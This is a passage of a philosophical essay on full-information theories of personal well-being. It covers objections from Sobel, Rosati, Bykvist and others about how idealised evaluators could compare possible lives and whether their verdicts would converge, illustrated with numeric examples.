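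These cases are especially awkward for Brandt. His cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish a person's desire to dine in company, and the desire would then be irrational by his test.

One asymptotic reply is that the diner's disgust comes from the narrowness of human attention. When he thinks about stomachs, he stops noticing the conversation. A stronger mind could picture the digestion, the conversation and the rest of the evening equally vividly, and might then give digestion no more weight than it deserves. Suppose Eₙ gives A's evening 5 points for the company and 2 for the food, subtracts 8/n for disgust, and gives a meal alone 2 points. E₁ scores the evening at −1 and would have A eat alone. E₂ scores it at 3, and later evaluators score it higher, so dinner with friends is better for A.

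This works only if the disgust fades. If every evaluator takes off the full 8 points, they all prefer that A eat alone, however powerful they are. Some of the disgust would probably fade in a mind that could attend to everything at once, but not necessarily all of it. A mind that imagines more vividly may even feel more disgust.

Railton's advice formulation offers another way out. A isn't picturing anyone's stomach, so even a disgusted advisor can see that A will have a pleasant evening and recommend it. Yet people often mind things they will never find out about. Most would rather not eat soup that the cook has spat in, even if they would enjoy it and never know. An advisor who felt the same way about eating among digesting companions would want A to stay at home, however happy A would be at the table.

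If the official would take the bribe after vividly imagining the money, the victims, the shame and the risk of prison, the bribe may be good for him and still wrong. A full-information theory of personal good is compatible with that. The case is harder for an ideal observer theory, which uses the evaluator's reactions to settle what is right, because an evaluator whom vivid facts can corrupt is a bad guide to what is right.

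A theorist who excludes digestion as irrelevant has to explain how it differs from the headache that Sidgwick's champagne drinker imagines. The drinker also loses a desire by imagining something unpleasant, and theorists treat that as a success. Tomorrow's headache seems relevant because it will hurt the drinker, while digestion will not hurt the diner. That distinction is sensible, but it already relies on a view about what is bad for people. If a fact counts as relevant whenever dwelling on it would change the desire, digestion is as relevant as the headache.

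### Better off dead

Sobel's last objection concerns an evaluator who has grown used to a far better existence than A's. This evaluator might see A's life as A would see her own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that A would be better off dead. Death is sometimes good for a person, so that conclusion is not absurd in itself. But as crazy88 and the co-author explain, Sobel worries that the evaluator might be reacting to the gap between its life and A's rather than to how good A's life is, which is what matters. They describe a method in which many versions of A, who have lived different lives, vote on what is best for her. They think this method avoids Sobel's other objections, but concede that the last one "plausibly retains its initial force".

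A comment on the essay, evidently by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, attributes the problem to a known human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences in the laboratory. A consistent evaluator would therefore have to judge outcomes directly, and would no longer see A's life as a terrible loss.

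To see how much this repair achieves, suppose A's life is worth 30 points, where 0 is no better than being dead, and Eₙ is used to a life worth 30 + 10n. Each evaluator subtracts half a point for every point by which a life falls short of the life it is used to. The table shows two ways of treating death.

| Evaluator | Life it is used to | Score for A's life | Death, with no penalty | Death, with the same penalty |
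|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 40 | 25 | 0 | −20 |
| E₆ | 90 | 0 | 0 | −45 |
| E₇ | 100 | −5 | 0 | −50 |
| E₂₀ | 230 | −70 | 0 | −115 |

If death carries no penalty, every evaluator from E₇ on prefers it for A. The widening gap makes the problem worse, because the bias grows with the evaluators' powers and they settle on the wrong answer. If the evaluators apply the same penalty to death, A's life leads by 45 points throughout, and the gap does no harm. A larger penalty for losses would make earlier evaluators prefer death in the first case, but no evaluator would prefer it in the second, however large the penalty.

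An evaluator can be consistent without applying the same penalty to death. It can hold that a diminished life is a continuing misery while death is nothing, as people who dread dementia often do. Even an evaluator that ignores its own position has to decide where death falls on its scale. It could rank death equal to a life worth 50 points, and so above A's life, without having circular preferences. Yudkowsky's remedy removes the bias that comes from comparing positions, but it doesn't determine how good a life must be to be worth living.

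Another commenter suggests that the evaluator would have no reason to recommend death, because it could recommend raising A to its own level. If that were possible, it might be excellent advice. But a theory of A's good has to rank the options actually open to her, so when nobody can raise her, it still has to rank living as she is against dying.

A wider gap in understanding need not produce contempt. Adults understand far more than toddlers or dogs do, yet very few conclude that toddlers and dogs would be better off dead, and their understanding helps them see what a small child enjoys. An evaluator's verdict may depend on whether she is asked if a life is good for the one living it or if she would want to live it herself. Someone who is sure that her dog has a good life might still prefer death to becoming a dog. Railton's formulation is closer to the second question, since A+, the idealised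 version of A, considers what to want if she were to find herself in A's condition, and that invites her to imagine what she would lose.

The charge of anthropomorphism is therefore too hasty here. Loss aversion is a contingent feature of human minds, so a stronger evaluator could lack it. But an evaluator might calmly and consistently judge A's life worse than death, and greater power would not remove that judgement. A defender can reply that no sound evaluator would judge an ordinary life this way. That is plausible, but mostly because ordinary lives seem worth living.

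### Which reactions are defects?

Some defects are easy to recognise without a view about what is good for A. Forgetting a fact, believing a falsehood and contradicting oneself are failures of accuracy or consistency, whatever the subject. Disgust at a dinner table, contempt for limited lives and calm that comes from no longer minding death are not failures of this kind if the person has the facts right.

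The difficulty already arises in human cases. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines Jackie, who thinks her life a great success and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position, judges the woman's life most pitiable, and says that her own life would not be worth living if this happened to her. That afternoon she discovers the affair. She then decides that her life is not pitiable after all, because it also contains friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell asks whether defence mechanisms have distorted her new judgement or whether she has become more sensitive to her whole situation. Her earlier verdict on the film may have been impartial, or it may have been hasty and cold. Knowing about the affair isn't enough to determine which reaction to trust.

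Rarity is a poor test of whether a reaction is a defect. It would exclude the diner's disgust, which few people share, but also the aims of Rawls's grass-counter, which belong to him however unusual they are. And nobody knows what reactions would be normal for a mind that has experienced a trillion lives.

A more promising test uses A's own values. Yudkowsky imagines himself as a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a great idea, and says he wouldn't want the strength of that craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He suggests that the evaluator should judge possible experiences by his current values instead of taking on the desires he would have in each of them. This gives the right answer about heroin, but a woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful might reject a love of dancing just as firmly. Full-information theories use an evaluator because current values can be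 mistaken in this way.

If A's current values are unreliable, the theorist could ask the evaluator which of its own reactions it endorses. But an addict may endorse his craving, and an evaluator disgusted by company may endorse its disgust. If the theorist removed the disgust before asking, they would be assuming that the evaluator should not endorse it.

Attempts to avoid relying on a single evaluator face the same difficulty. crazy88 and the co-author warn that if most of A's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing the voters at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Someone would have to select the sane voters, and where madness depends on what a voter cares about, that selection partly decides the vote.

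The decision to remove a feeling such as disgust from an evaluator is a judgement of value. Suppose two evaluators have the same facts and powers, and both reason flawlessly. One feels disgust at company and prefers that A eat alone. The other is identical except that a theorist has removed the disgust, and it prefers that she dine with friends. Calling the second evaluator an improvement implies that disgust should not weigh against the pleasures of company, which is already a view about what is good for A. The theory was supposed to derive such views from the evaluator's preferences.

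Brandt tried to avoid this. Velleman notes that Brandt described cognitive psychotherapy as "value-free reflection", which relies on facts alone. Other theorists allowed for sorting but didn't explain how to do it. Neither Harsanyi's condition on mood nor Firth's phrase "otherwise normal" settles whether disgust at company should count.

The tracking reading can explain why some reactions are defects and others are not, since a defect is a reaction that makes the evaluator worse at detecting a value that exists anyway. But the theorist then needs other evidence of that value, and the evaluator no longer explains why anything is good. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent value for a reaction to miss. As Sobel notes, the attitudes this reading relies on are neither true nor false, so disgust cannot be a mistake in the way that a false belief is.

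A defender of the constitutive reading could count every reaction that survives full information and sound reasoning, without sorting them. The theory would then not rely on prior judgements about what is good for A. But if disgust at company persists along the whole series, she must accept that A would be better off eating alone, and if every evaluator from E₇ on wants A dead, she must accept that A would be better off dead.

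## Could any single mind appreciate and compare every life?

Even an evaluator whose reactions nobody would call defective has to compare A's possible lives. Sobel argued in his 1994 paper that no evaluator could do this properly, and concluded that the full-information approach is "unworkable". His argument applies even to two lives, if they differ enough, so extra speed and storage don't answer it.

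### Three ways to learn about a life

As crazy88 and a co-author explain, Sobel relies on two claims: that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose A could spend her life in a remote fishing village, knowing little of the world outside, or become a surgeon in a large city. If she became a surgeon, she couldn't learn from reading about the village what it is like to feel completely at home there. She couldn't find out by moving there at fifty either, because, unlike a villager who had never left, she would keep noticing what the village lacked.

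The argument then runs as follows:

1. An evaluator can rank A's lives correctly only if it appreciates what each of them would be like for A.
2. It must learn this either from descriptions or by living the lives.
3. For some lives, a description leaves out something that matters.
4. If the evaluator lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones, it doesn't experience the later ones as A would.
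5. If it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it may be unable to judge the lives it then remembers.
6. So no evaluator can rank all of A's lives correctly.

The claim about descriptions rests on the idea that some experiences carry information nobody can get any other way. The usual example is Frank Jackson's Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learnt every physical fact about colour from books and television. When she walks out and sees something red, she seems to discover what red looks like. If living in the village resembles seeing red in this respect, even a complete written record of village life would leave something out.

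In the serial model, the evaluator lives the lives in sequence and keeps its memories. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, the LessWrong commentary on Sobel's paper, presents a dilemma for this model, in which the evaluator must live either the same life that A would have lived or a different one. If the evaluator remembers being a surgeon while living in the village, its life there differs from A's, because A would have no such memories. It could live the same life only by losing them. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If every life included 1963, the news would shock the evaluator only the first time.

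Sobel therefore considered the amnesia model the most plausible. Campbell compares it to having a dream that seems real while it lasts, then waking and remembering it vividly along with earlier dreams. While the evaluator is living in the village, it remembers no other life, so the city can't spoil the experience. But when the memories return, the evaluator recalls the village as someone who has also been a surgeon and much else. Sobel thought that suddenly recollecting a life from this new point of view might be so unlike living it that the evaluator could not judge that life adequately.

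A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* objects that people judge lives without difficulty. If Alice spends her only day reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, Alice has the better life. The reply in the same thread is that solving an easy case doesn't show that every case can be solved, just as showing that one program halts doesn't refute Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Sobel's argument allows an easy verdict about Alice and Bob but casts doubt on comparisons between lives that form very different people. Some of the choices that matter most involve such comparisons, such as whether to emigrate or enter a religious order.

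### Does the evaluator need the experience?

In a 2006 doctoral thesis, summarised in *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa denies that the evaluator has to live the lives. He argues that it could assess a life flawlessly from propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case), without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense".

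Sobel's own example of the man who has never tasted pineapple supports Tupa. Someone who knew enough about the man's palate could tell him that he would love pineapple, even if she had never tasted it herself. He still wouldn't know the taste, but he would know enough to decide whether to try it. In the same way, an evaluator might know how contented A would be on each day in the village, what she would regret and how, at eighty, she would speak of her life. It could then give her good advice without having experienced village life itself.

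This works well on the tracking reading, where any reliable evidence of what is good for A is enough. On the constitutive reading, the evaluator must itself come to prefer one life. Suppose it knows that A would love the village if she lived there, and that as a surgeon she would pity anyone who lived there. The evaluator still has to decide how much each reaction counts, and a fuller description would add more reactions to weigh. Tupa's evaluator also lacks the vivid imagination that Sidgwick required, though a mind that never underrates a dimly imagined harm may not need it.

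In *On Omnisubjectivity*, Keller (2025) doubts that Mary could fully grasp red before seeing it, even if she were an alien, an angel or a god. He points out that Jackson's argument would fail immediately if only some contingent weakness of human minds kept Mary from knowing what red is like. If he is right, neither E₁ nor E₁₀₀₀ can learn what red looks like from a book.

But a sufficiently powerful evaluator doesn't have to rely on books. If it could put its own mind into the state of someone seeing red, it would know what red looks like without leaving the room. The limits of descriptions therefore count against a stronger mind only if it also can't learn what lives are like by living them or simulating them completely.

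### An advisor with no character of its own

Rosati's argument concerns the advisor's character more than its memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains that choosing between lives differs from choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for other people and one of stubborn obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities she will develop and which she will stifle. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to change its character so readily that it had no independent personality from which to prefer one to the other.

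Norlin thinks Rosati has not shown that such an advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The criticism is fair, and it fits the asymptotic reading, which relies on the difference between what people can imagine and what is possible. For example, mathematicians can describe a five-dimensional cube without contradiction, though nobody can picture one.

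People who change give further reason to doubt that no single mind could appreciate and compare different lives. A man who was obtuse at twenty and considerate at fifty may remember both ways of living very well. Yet he has a settled character, and he is probably ashamed of how he treated his friends. So one mind can know both lives and still prefer one of them.

That man judges as a considerate person, however. Another man, tender at twenty and hardened by fifty, may remember his old sympathy as a weakness that cost him sleep. Both men know both lives and have a definite preference, but their preferences are opposite. If the advisor has a settled character, someone has to explain why it should resemble the first man and not the second. If it has no settled character, it is hard to see why it would prefer either life. Better memory or reasoning wouldn't decide between the two men, so Rosati's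 argument has some force even if Norlin is right about the imagination. (She also argues that a person may not care what her advisor wants, which is a separate problem.)

Norlin offers Rosati's opponents a compromise. Rosati's arguments apply to theories in which the advisor knows everything about a person's options. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" means only everything the person herself can know. For example, an obtuse woman's advisor would understand only as much about sympathy as the woman herself could. A defender of the asymptotic reading can't accept this compromise, because it ties the evaluator's knowledge to the limits of an actual human mind.

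### What power can and cannot fix

Some of the tasks that critics set the evaluator are contradictory. Nobody can live in the village knowing nothing of the city while also remembering it, or be both moved and unmoved by the same friend's distress at the same moment. A more powerful mind couldn't do these things either, but in the amnesia model the evaluator avoids the contradiction by entering the different states at different times.

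Campbell considers an evaluator who must compare a life in which a man becomes a sadist with one in which he becomes a philanthropist. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate the sadist's delight in causing suffering and the philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same time, since fully appreciating a life requires being inside it. But he denies that comparing the lives requires appreciating both at once. People compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream all the time, even though nobody can fully taste each one separately at the same moment.

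They do so by remembering, and greater power does bring better memory. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against Rosati. According to the summary in *Against utilitarianism*, he argues that enough memory can make it possible to appreciate differing viewpoints. Human memories fade, and people rewrite them without noticing. A stronger mind could remember the villager's happiness exactly as she felt it, along with the ignorance that made it possible.

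Campbell adds that a person's memory of an experience already contains much of their viewpoint. A woman at dinner with friends may be struck by the dessert and by a kind word from someone who is rarely kind. Another guest with different habits would notice other things. But an evaluator who lived through the evening as this woman, with no memory of being anyone else, would notice exactly what she noticed. Its own traits could distort the experience only afterwards, and it could correct the distortion by living through the evening again.

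Perfect recall cannot make the evaluator feel the same way about a life now as when living it. A woman whose attitude has changed may remember precisely how much she adored a boyfriend at sixteen and still have no idea what she saw in him. The evaluator could similarly know that A the villager would rate her life at 9, remember feeling that way about it, and now rate it at 4. So part of Sobel's worry about recovered memories remains even if the memories are flawless.

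Campbell discusses a similar case, in which the evaluator is always obtuse when it wakes from the lives it has been living. It might never do justice to a life of sympathy, however often it lived one. He thinks that experiencing so many perspectives would make it less obtuse. *Against utilitarianism* objects that he is treating the evaluator as a human being, as it also says of Sobel. The objection seems fair, because experience often makes people less obtuse but needn't have that effect on every possible mind. Even if it did, the evaluator would then judge as a sympathetic person, and someone who preferred the obtuse life could call that a bias.

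### Comparing lives two at a time

In Campbell's own model, the evaluator compares lives in pairs, returning to each life as often as it likes, with amnesia each time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each tie and none for a loss. The evaluator declares a tie, or "rough equality", when it can't confidently say which of two lives is better.

Campbell introduced the points because rough equality can produce awkward results. Suppose life X has a satisfaction level of 6, life Y 5.4 and life Z 4.8, and the evaluator notices only differences larger than 1. It finds X roughly equal to Y and Y roughly equal to Z, but can tell that X is better than Z. X gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2, and Z gets 1 + 0 = 1. The points give the correct order, even though the evaluator could not tell which life was better in two of the three comparisons. If the threshold is the same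 for every comparison, a less satisfying life never gets more points than a more satisfying one.

This success depends on Campbell asking the evaluator only how good the experience of a life is from the inside, not what a person's good is as a whole. He thinks a life already has some level of satisfaction for the evaluator to detect, and he remarks that even a laboratory rat might manage such comparisons by pressing levers. Rosati's worry has little force here, because a creature doesn't need a settled character to tell which of two experiences felt better.

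Railton's A+ has a harder task, because it must say what it would want A to want. Campbell explains that the two tasks differ because the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he expects that most people, if idealised, would not want such a life for their actual selves. So a ranking by satisfaction can't replace a ranking by informed preference unless pleasure is all that matters.

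If the evaluator reports preferences instead of satisfaction, its pairwise comparisons may form a cycle. Suppose A could live in the village, work as a surgeon or become a parish priest, and the evaluator scores each life in three respects.

| Life | Family | Work | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Surgery | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose also that the evaluator prefers whichever life in a pair is better in more respects. The village beats the parish on family and work, the parish beats surgery on family and faith, and surgery beats the village on work and faith. Each life wins once and loses once, so each gets two points.

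If we add a second parish exactly like the first, the village beats both parishes and rises to four points, surgery loses to both and stays at two, and each parish gets three. The points now rank the village above surgery, although neither life has changed and the evaluator still prefers surgery when it compares the two directly. Campbell's points can't create a scale where none exists, though they work well when they smooth over small errors about a real one.

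A better evaluator might avoid the circle by deciding how much family, work and faith matter relative to one another. It would then judge all three lives by a single set of priorities, which a villager, a priest and a surgeon would probably set differently. If the evaluator compares lives in pairs, it does not have to survey every life at once, but it still needs a settled view of what matters to reach consistent verdicts.

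### A mind that shares every perspective

Theologians have long discussed a mind without limits. Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity*, argues that an omniscient God must grasp the first-person perspective of every conscious being with perfect accuracy and completeness. Such a God would know what it is like to be any person or any dog.

Zagzebski's model is human empathy, and she draws on Julinna Oxley's account of it. Oxley describes sharing the feelings of a friend whose mother has died. The friend had a difficult relationship with her mother, while Oxley gets on well with her own. To empathise, Oxley has to imagine the loss as her friend feels it, perhaps with anger and guilt mixed into the grief. She also keeps her own perspective and remains aware that her grief is a copy of someone else's. Zagzebski extends this to all of a person's conscious states, which she calls "total empathy", and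 thinks God has it perfectly.

This double perspective suggests a reply to Rosati, because a mind could reproduce both the sympathetic person's concern and the obtuse person's calm while keeping a settled character of its own. Zagzebski also conjectures that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, but a copy of a judgement or choice is not itself a judgement or choice. If so, an evaluator could feel the sadist's delight without approving of cruelty, or grasp the surgeon's low opinion of village life without sharing it.

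The mind's verdict would then come from its own underlying perspective. If that perspective is God's, the verdict may be wise, and Zagzebski thinks a being with such empathy would understand much more deeply what is good for a person. But a full-information theory bases A's good on A's own informed preferences. If the underlying perspective is A's, someone still has to specify whether it is hers as a villager or as a surgeon.

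Keller doubts that God could share people's perspectives in every sense. If God knew every first-person truth in the way its subject does, he would know both "I am in pain", because one person is, and "I am not in pain", because another isn't, which looks like a contradiction. The claim that God occupies every perspective raises a similar difficulty. It is trivial if it only means that he understands how the perspectives differ, but if it means that he believes what each person believes about herself, he would have false beliefs about who he is. Keller leaves open the more modest possibility that God knows what every experience is like.

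An evaluator of lives needs only that more modest knowledge, and can get it more easily than God could. If one can know an experience from the inside only by having it, a perfectly good God would have to feel envy and lust to know what they are like, which is a problem for theologians. Nothing prevents A's evaluator from feeling envy, so it can learn what envy is like by feeling it.

Another of Zagzebski's conjectures is more troubling for full-information theories. She suggests that a possible being who never exists has no subjectivity, so there is no such thing as what a piece of chocolate would taste like to it. On this view, conscious experience belongs only to the actual world. A exists, but she will live at most one of her possible lives. If the conjecture also covers lives that actual people could have lived but don't, and A becomes a surgeon, then there is no experience of her village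 life for even a perfectly empathetic God to grasp.

An evaluator might get round this by creating the experience, living in the village as A would have, but the evaluator's version could match A's only if there were a fact about how A would have experienced it. Zagzebski offers the conjecture tentatively and says the rest of her account doesn't entail it. In a later paper, she goes further and concludes that God is a co-subject of every conscious state she has. That brings God closer to the experiences people actually have but doesn't supply the ones they never had.

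### When both perspectives are known

Suppose an evaluator overcomes all these obstacles and knows exactly how A would feel about every life from inside every other. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a case in which this still isn't enough. A is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, her standards will be less exacting and she will prefer to be married. With illustrative numbers, her attitudes might look like this:

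| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| A, if she marries | 3 | 5 |
| A, if she stays single | 5 | 3 |

A weak evaluator might know only one row or get some of the numbers wrong, while a stronger one knows both rows exactly. But single life scores higher in the top row and marriage scores higher in the bottom row, and nothing in the table determines which row counts. Adding up the columns doesn't help, because each comes to 8. Using the row for whichever life A ends up living gives the strange result that the other life is always better for her. Bykvist objects that rules like this are useless for making decisions, since A would need to know what she would choose before she could work out what was best.

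Bykvist accepts that full information would make A's two possible selves agree about some desires, but not all. It works for desires that a person has only on condition that she would keep them. If the single A wants to be married only as long as she would still want it once she was, learning how dissatisfied she would be as a wife will change her mind.

Desires based on ideals, by contrast, need not depend on the person continuing to have them. A person who thinks marriage sacred may want to be married whether or not she would go on wanting it, and an honest person can want to be honest even in a future where she no longer cares about honesty. Such people can know exactly how their attitudes will change and still want what they want now. Heathwood makes a related point in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, where he calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature and sees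 nothing incoherent in a fully informed person coming to want different things for their own sake.

Bykvist shows that the theory can go wrong even if it relies only on comparisons that A would endorse in either life. Let positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she dislikes it, and zero that she is neutral. Suppose that in life x she would rate x at 0 and life y at −2, and that in life y she would rate x at 8 and y at 6. She prefers x in both lives, but it is odd to call x better for her, because she would feel neutral about x if she lived it and would be glad of her life if she lived y.

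The same rule can produce a circle when there are three lives, even if A's preferences are perfectly consistent in each of them. To use the earlier lives again:

- **In the village**, she prefers surgery to the village and the village to the parish.
- **In the parish**, she prefers the village to the parish and the parish to surgery.
- **In surgery**, she prefers the parish to surgery and surgery to the village.

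A would prefer the village to the parish whether she lived in the village or the parish. She would also prefer the parish to surgery, and surgery to the village, in either of the lives being compared. So if one life is better than another whenever A would prefer it in both, the village is better than the parish, the parish is better than surgery, and surgery is better than the village. An evaluator who knew all these preferences perfectly would still find this circle.

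Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life she leads. To compare marriage with single life, we use the diagonal of the table, which shows how much A would favour being married if she were married and being single if she were single. Here both numbers are 3, so the two lives are equally good for her. Bykvist's own numbers for a case of this type give a clearer result. Suppose his first life is marriage. If A married, she would rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0. If she stayed single, she would rate marriage at 8 and single life at 6. She would still envy the other life either way, but the diagonal compares −2 with 6, so she is better off single.

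Bykvist's selves never have to compare their lives with anyone else's, which also avoids a weakness in the parliament of A's possible selves that crazy88 and a co-author propose. They concede that no member would have the experience to compare her own life with all the others, so members might overrate or underrate parts of their own lives. They add that this might be fatal to a theory meant to define what is good for a person, though perhaps not to a method of finding out what is good for them.

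If the diagonal settles what is good for A, no single mind has to appreciate both lives from one standpoint, and most of the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati raise no longer matter. A powerful evaluator might still help compare how strongly A would favour different lives. Bykvist thinks such comparisons make sense, and suggests measuring each attitude against something the same self is indifferent to. But this role departs substantially from the constitutive reading, because the evaluator would only be measuring A's attitudes, and its own preferences would play no part in making a life good for her.

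The diagonal also brings back a problem that Sidgwick tried to solve by idealising, which is that corrupted desires can leave a man contented with a poor life. Bykvist's rule counts the man's contentment fully in favour of that life, provided his desires qualify. Bykvist assumes that they have already passed whatever tests of rationality, autonomy and authenticity a theorist imposes, and he allows for theories that also require a life to be worth wanting. But someone has to judge the man's life from a standpoint other than his own to decide whether his contentment passes.

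## Do the verdicts agree as evaluators become more powerful?

An evaluator can settle what is good for A only if stronger evaluators don't keep overturning its verdicts. On the asymptotic reading, a series of evaluators whose verdicts never stop changing gives no answer. But many series could start from A, since they might learn things in different orders or improve faster in some respects than in others. If one series converges on surgery and another on the village, together they imply that surgery is both better and worse for A than the village.

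A cautious defender can say that x is better than y for A only if every admissible series eventually prefers x. The resulting ranking is consistent as long as each evaluator is. But this definition doesn't rank x and y when series disagree, and the defender has to explain which series are admissible. How many of A's options it can rank depends on how often evaluators who start from her reach the same preferences.

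### Too many voices

People's values change as they age. Sobel pointed out in his 1994 paper that a person therefore has many idealised versions, one for each time of her life, and that their advice may conflict. Suppose A inherits £10,000 at twenty and can spend it on travel or save it for her old age. We could idealise her as she is at twenty or as she will be at sixty. Both idealised selves know how much she would enjoy the trip and how poor she would be at eighty without the money. But the younger cares most about adventure and the older about security, so they disagree about what she should do.

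Full information removes some conflicts between a person's younger and older selves. Many twenty-year-olds neglect their old age because they can't imagine it, and a vivid forecast might change their minds. But a twenty-year-old who can clearly picture being poor at eighty might still think a trip now is worth it.

crazy88 and a co-author consider three replies and find problems with each. A theorist could let one age decide, but the choice of age looks ad hoc. It may seem natural to choose A at the end of her life, when she has the most experience. At twenty, however, she has many possible last days, and the dying surgeon may disagree with the dying villager.

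Another reply is to combine the advice, but this requires a common scale. Suppose the younger self scores travel at 9 and saving at 4, while the older self scores travel at 60 and saving at 70. Adding the scores gives 69 for travel and 74 for saving. But if the older self's numbers are larger only because she uses a scale ten times as long, her scores should be divided by ten, and the totals become 15 for travel and 11 for saving, which reverses the ranking.

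The remaining reply is that fully informed selves of every age would agree. As crazy88 and the co-author observe, this is a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

*Against utilitarianism* suggests accommodating the disagreement by dropping the requirement that an evaluator never errs. It would then be acceptable for A's idealised selves to contradict each other occasionally. This works on the tracking reading, just as two good doctors can disagree about a patient without casting doubt on medicine. But on the constitutive reading, it's hard to see what either self could be wrong about, since there is no fact about A's good apart from what the selves prefer.

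### The same facts, pictured differently

Two evaluators may disagree even if they idealise A at the same moment and give her the same facts. Velleman objected to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy that different ways of vividly representing the same facts can affect desire differently.

Suppose that A, as a surgeon, would operate on 6,000 patients, of whom 30 would die. One evaluator pictures the 30 funerals and turns against surgery. Another pictures the other 5,970 patients going home to their families and is drawn to it. Neither evaluator has a false belief, and both images are fully vivid.

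A more powerful evaluator could picture all 6,000 patients, but its power wouldn't determine which way of picturing them should shape its desires. It could picture them as a single crowd, in which the thirty are hard to find, or one at a time, so that each death has its full effect. It could also spend equal time on each patient or more time on those who suffered most. All of these representations are complete, and greater power makes more of them available.

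Velleman also gave a more general reason to expect disagreement. No actual person could know everything, so a theorist who imagines a person, A, knowing everything must also imagine A's psychology altered. Many alterations would make this possible, and they may leave A with different desires. The question of what A would want if she knew everything may then have no single answer. The theorist can remove the ambiguity by specifying one alteration, but needs a reason for the choice other than liking its result.

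### When the order matters

Someone who discovers philosophy before falling in love may come to value different things from someone who falls in love first, even if both eventually have the same experiences. If the order of experiences also affects what idealised evaluators value, the verdict depends on which of two equally informed evaluators we consult.

Suppose A's concern for strangers is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading a cynical novel would halve whatever concern she had at the time, and befriending an aid worker would add 0.3. An evaluator whose concern is above 0.5 wants A to work for a relief agency, and one whose concern is below 0.5 wants her to work for a bank.

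| Order | At the start | After the first experience | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then friendship | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Relief agency |
| Friendship, then novel | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Bank |

Both evaluators have read the same novel and had the same friend, and neither has made a mistake. Suppose nothing else they could learn is relevant to the choice. Then if each evaluator were followed by a series of more powerful ones, each series would keep its starting verdict, and the two series would never agree.

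The order matters here because one experience multiplies A's concern and the other adds to it. If the novel subtracted 0.25 instead, she would end at 0.55 either way. An evaluator's power doesn't guarantee that most real influences only add or subtract, or that the effects of order mostly cancel out over a long education. A defender might hope for either, and may be right, but both are claims about how minds respond to experience.

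A more powerful mind could repeat the experiences, as Brandt recommends. If it keeps alternating between the friendship and the novel, its concern approaches 0.6 after each spell of friendship and 0.3 after each reading of the novel, whichever came first. These values lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the evaluator changes its mind every time. If the effects instead wear off with repetition, its concern may settle, but the early experiences will have influenced it more than the later ones.

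It could also take in the novel and the friendship at once, and the result would then depend on how its mind combines them. The novel might halve only the concern A began with, giving 0.55, or halve the total including what the friendship adds, giving 0.4. The idea of full information gives no reason to prefer either kind of mind.

Ten experiences can be had in 3,628,800 orders. An evaluator could try every order, starting afresh each time, and learn exactly how often each verdict occurs, but it would still have to decide how to combine the verdicts.

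Even perfect agreement might come about for the wrong reason. Imagine a book with no false statements that turns every reader into an egoist, whatever they have read before. Any evaluator who learns everything has read it, so every series ends in egoism. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing and refuse to open it, while those who have read it think it showed them the truth. Finding that the book would have been as persuasive with a different message would not necessarily show that it corrupts its readers, since people grow attached to whatever town they are brought up in, and few would call that attachment a corruption. On the constitutive reading, the egoists' agreement settles what is valuable if reading the book counts as an improvement, and the theorist has to decide whether it does.

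### Which limit?

Suppose a theorist defines A's good as whatever five copies of A would agree on after discussing it for a century. Fifty copies might notice something that five missed, and another century of discussion might change their minds. Someone should perhaps also check the discussion for mistakes, and then check that review for mistakes too. A longer procedure always seems better than the one proposed, so it is hard to justify stopping at any point.

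The asymptotic reading may have more than one limit to take, although it looks like the ideal response because it never has to pick a stopping point. Suppose an evaluator has reflected for r years and checked its reasoning c times. Reflection makes it more willing to take risks on A's behalf, while each check turns up more things that could go wrong. It scores the adventurous life at 10r/(r + c) and the quiet life at 5.

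- **If years of reflection are always twice the rounds of checking**, the adventurous life scores 6.67, however large both numbers become.
- **If rounds of checking are always twice the years of reflection**, the adventurous life scores 3.33, however large both numbers become.

In both series, reflection and checking grow without bound and never decline. Yet the evaluators in one series always prefer the adventurous life, while those in the other always prefer the quiet one. So requiring evaluators to improve in every respect doesn't determine a verdict, because it doesn't specify how fast they should improve in each.

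A third series could alternate between evaluators from the first two. Its evaluators might have 2 years of reflection and 1 round of checking, then 2 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 8 and 16, and so on. Each is at least as capable as the last in both respects, yet the score keeps alternating between 6.67 and 3.33. The same construction works whenever two series disagree and each eventually matches or surpasses every evaluator in the other in all capacities. So a defender who could show that every such mixed series settles on an answer would also have shown that all the series settle on the same one.

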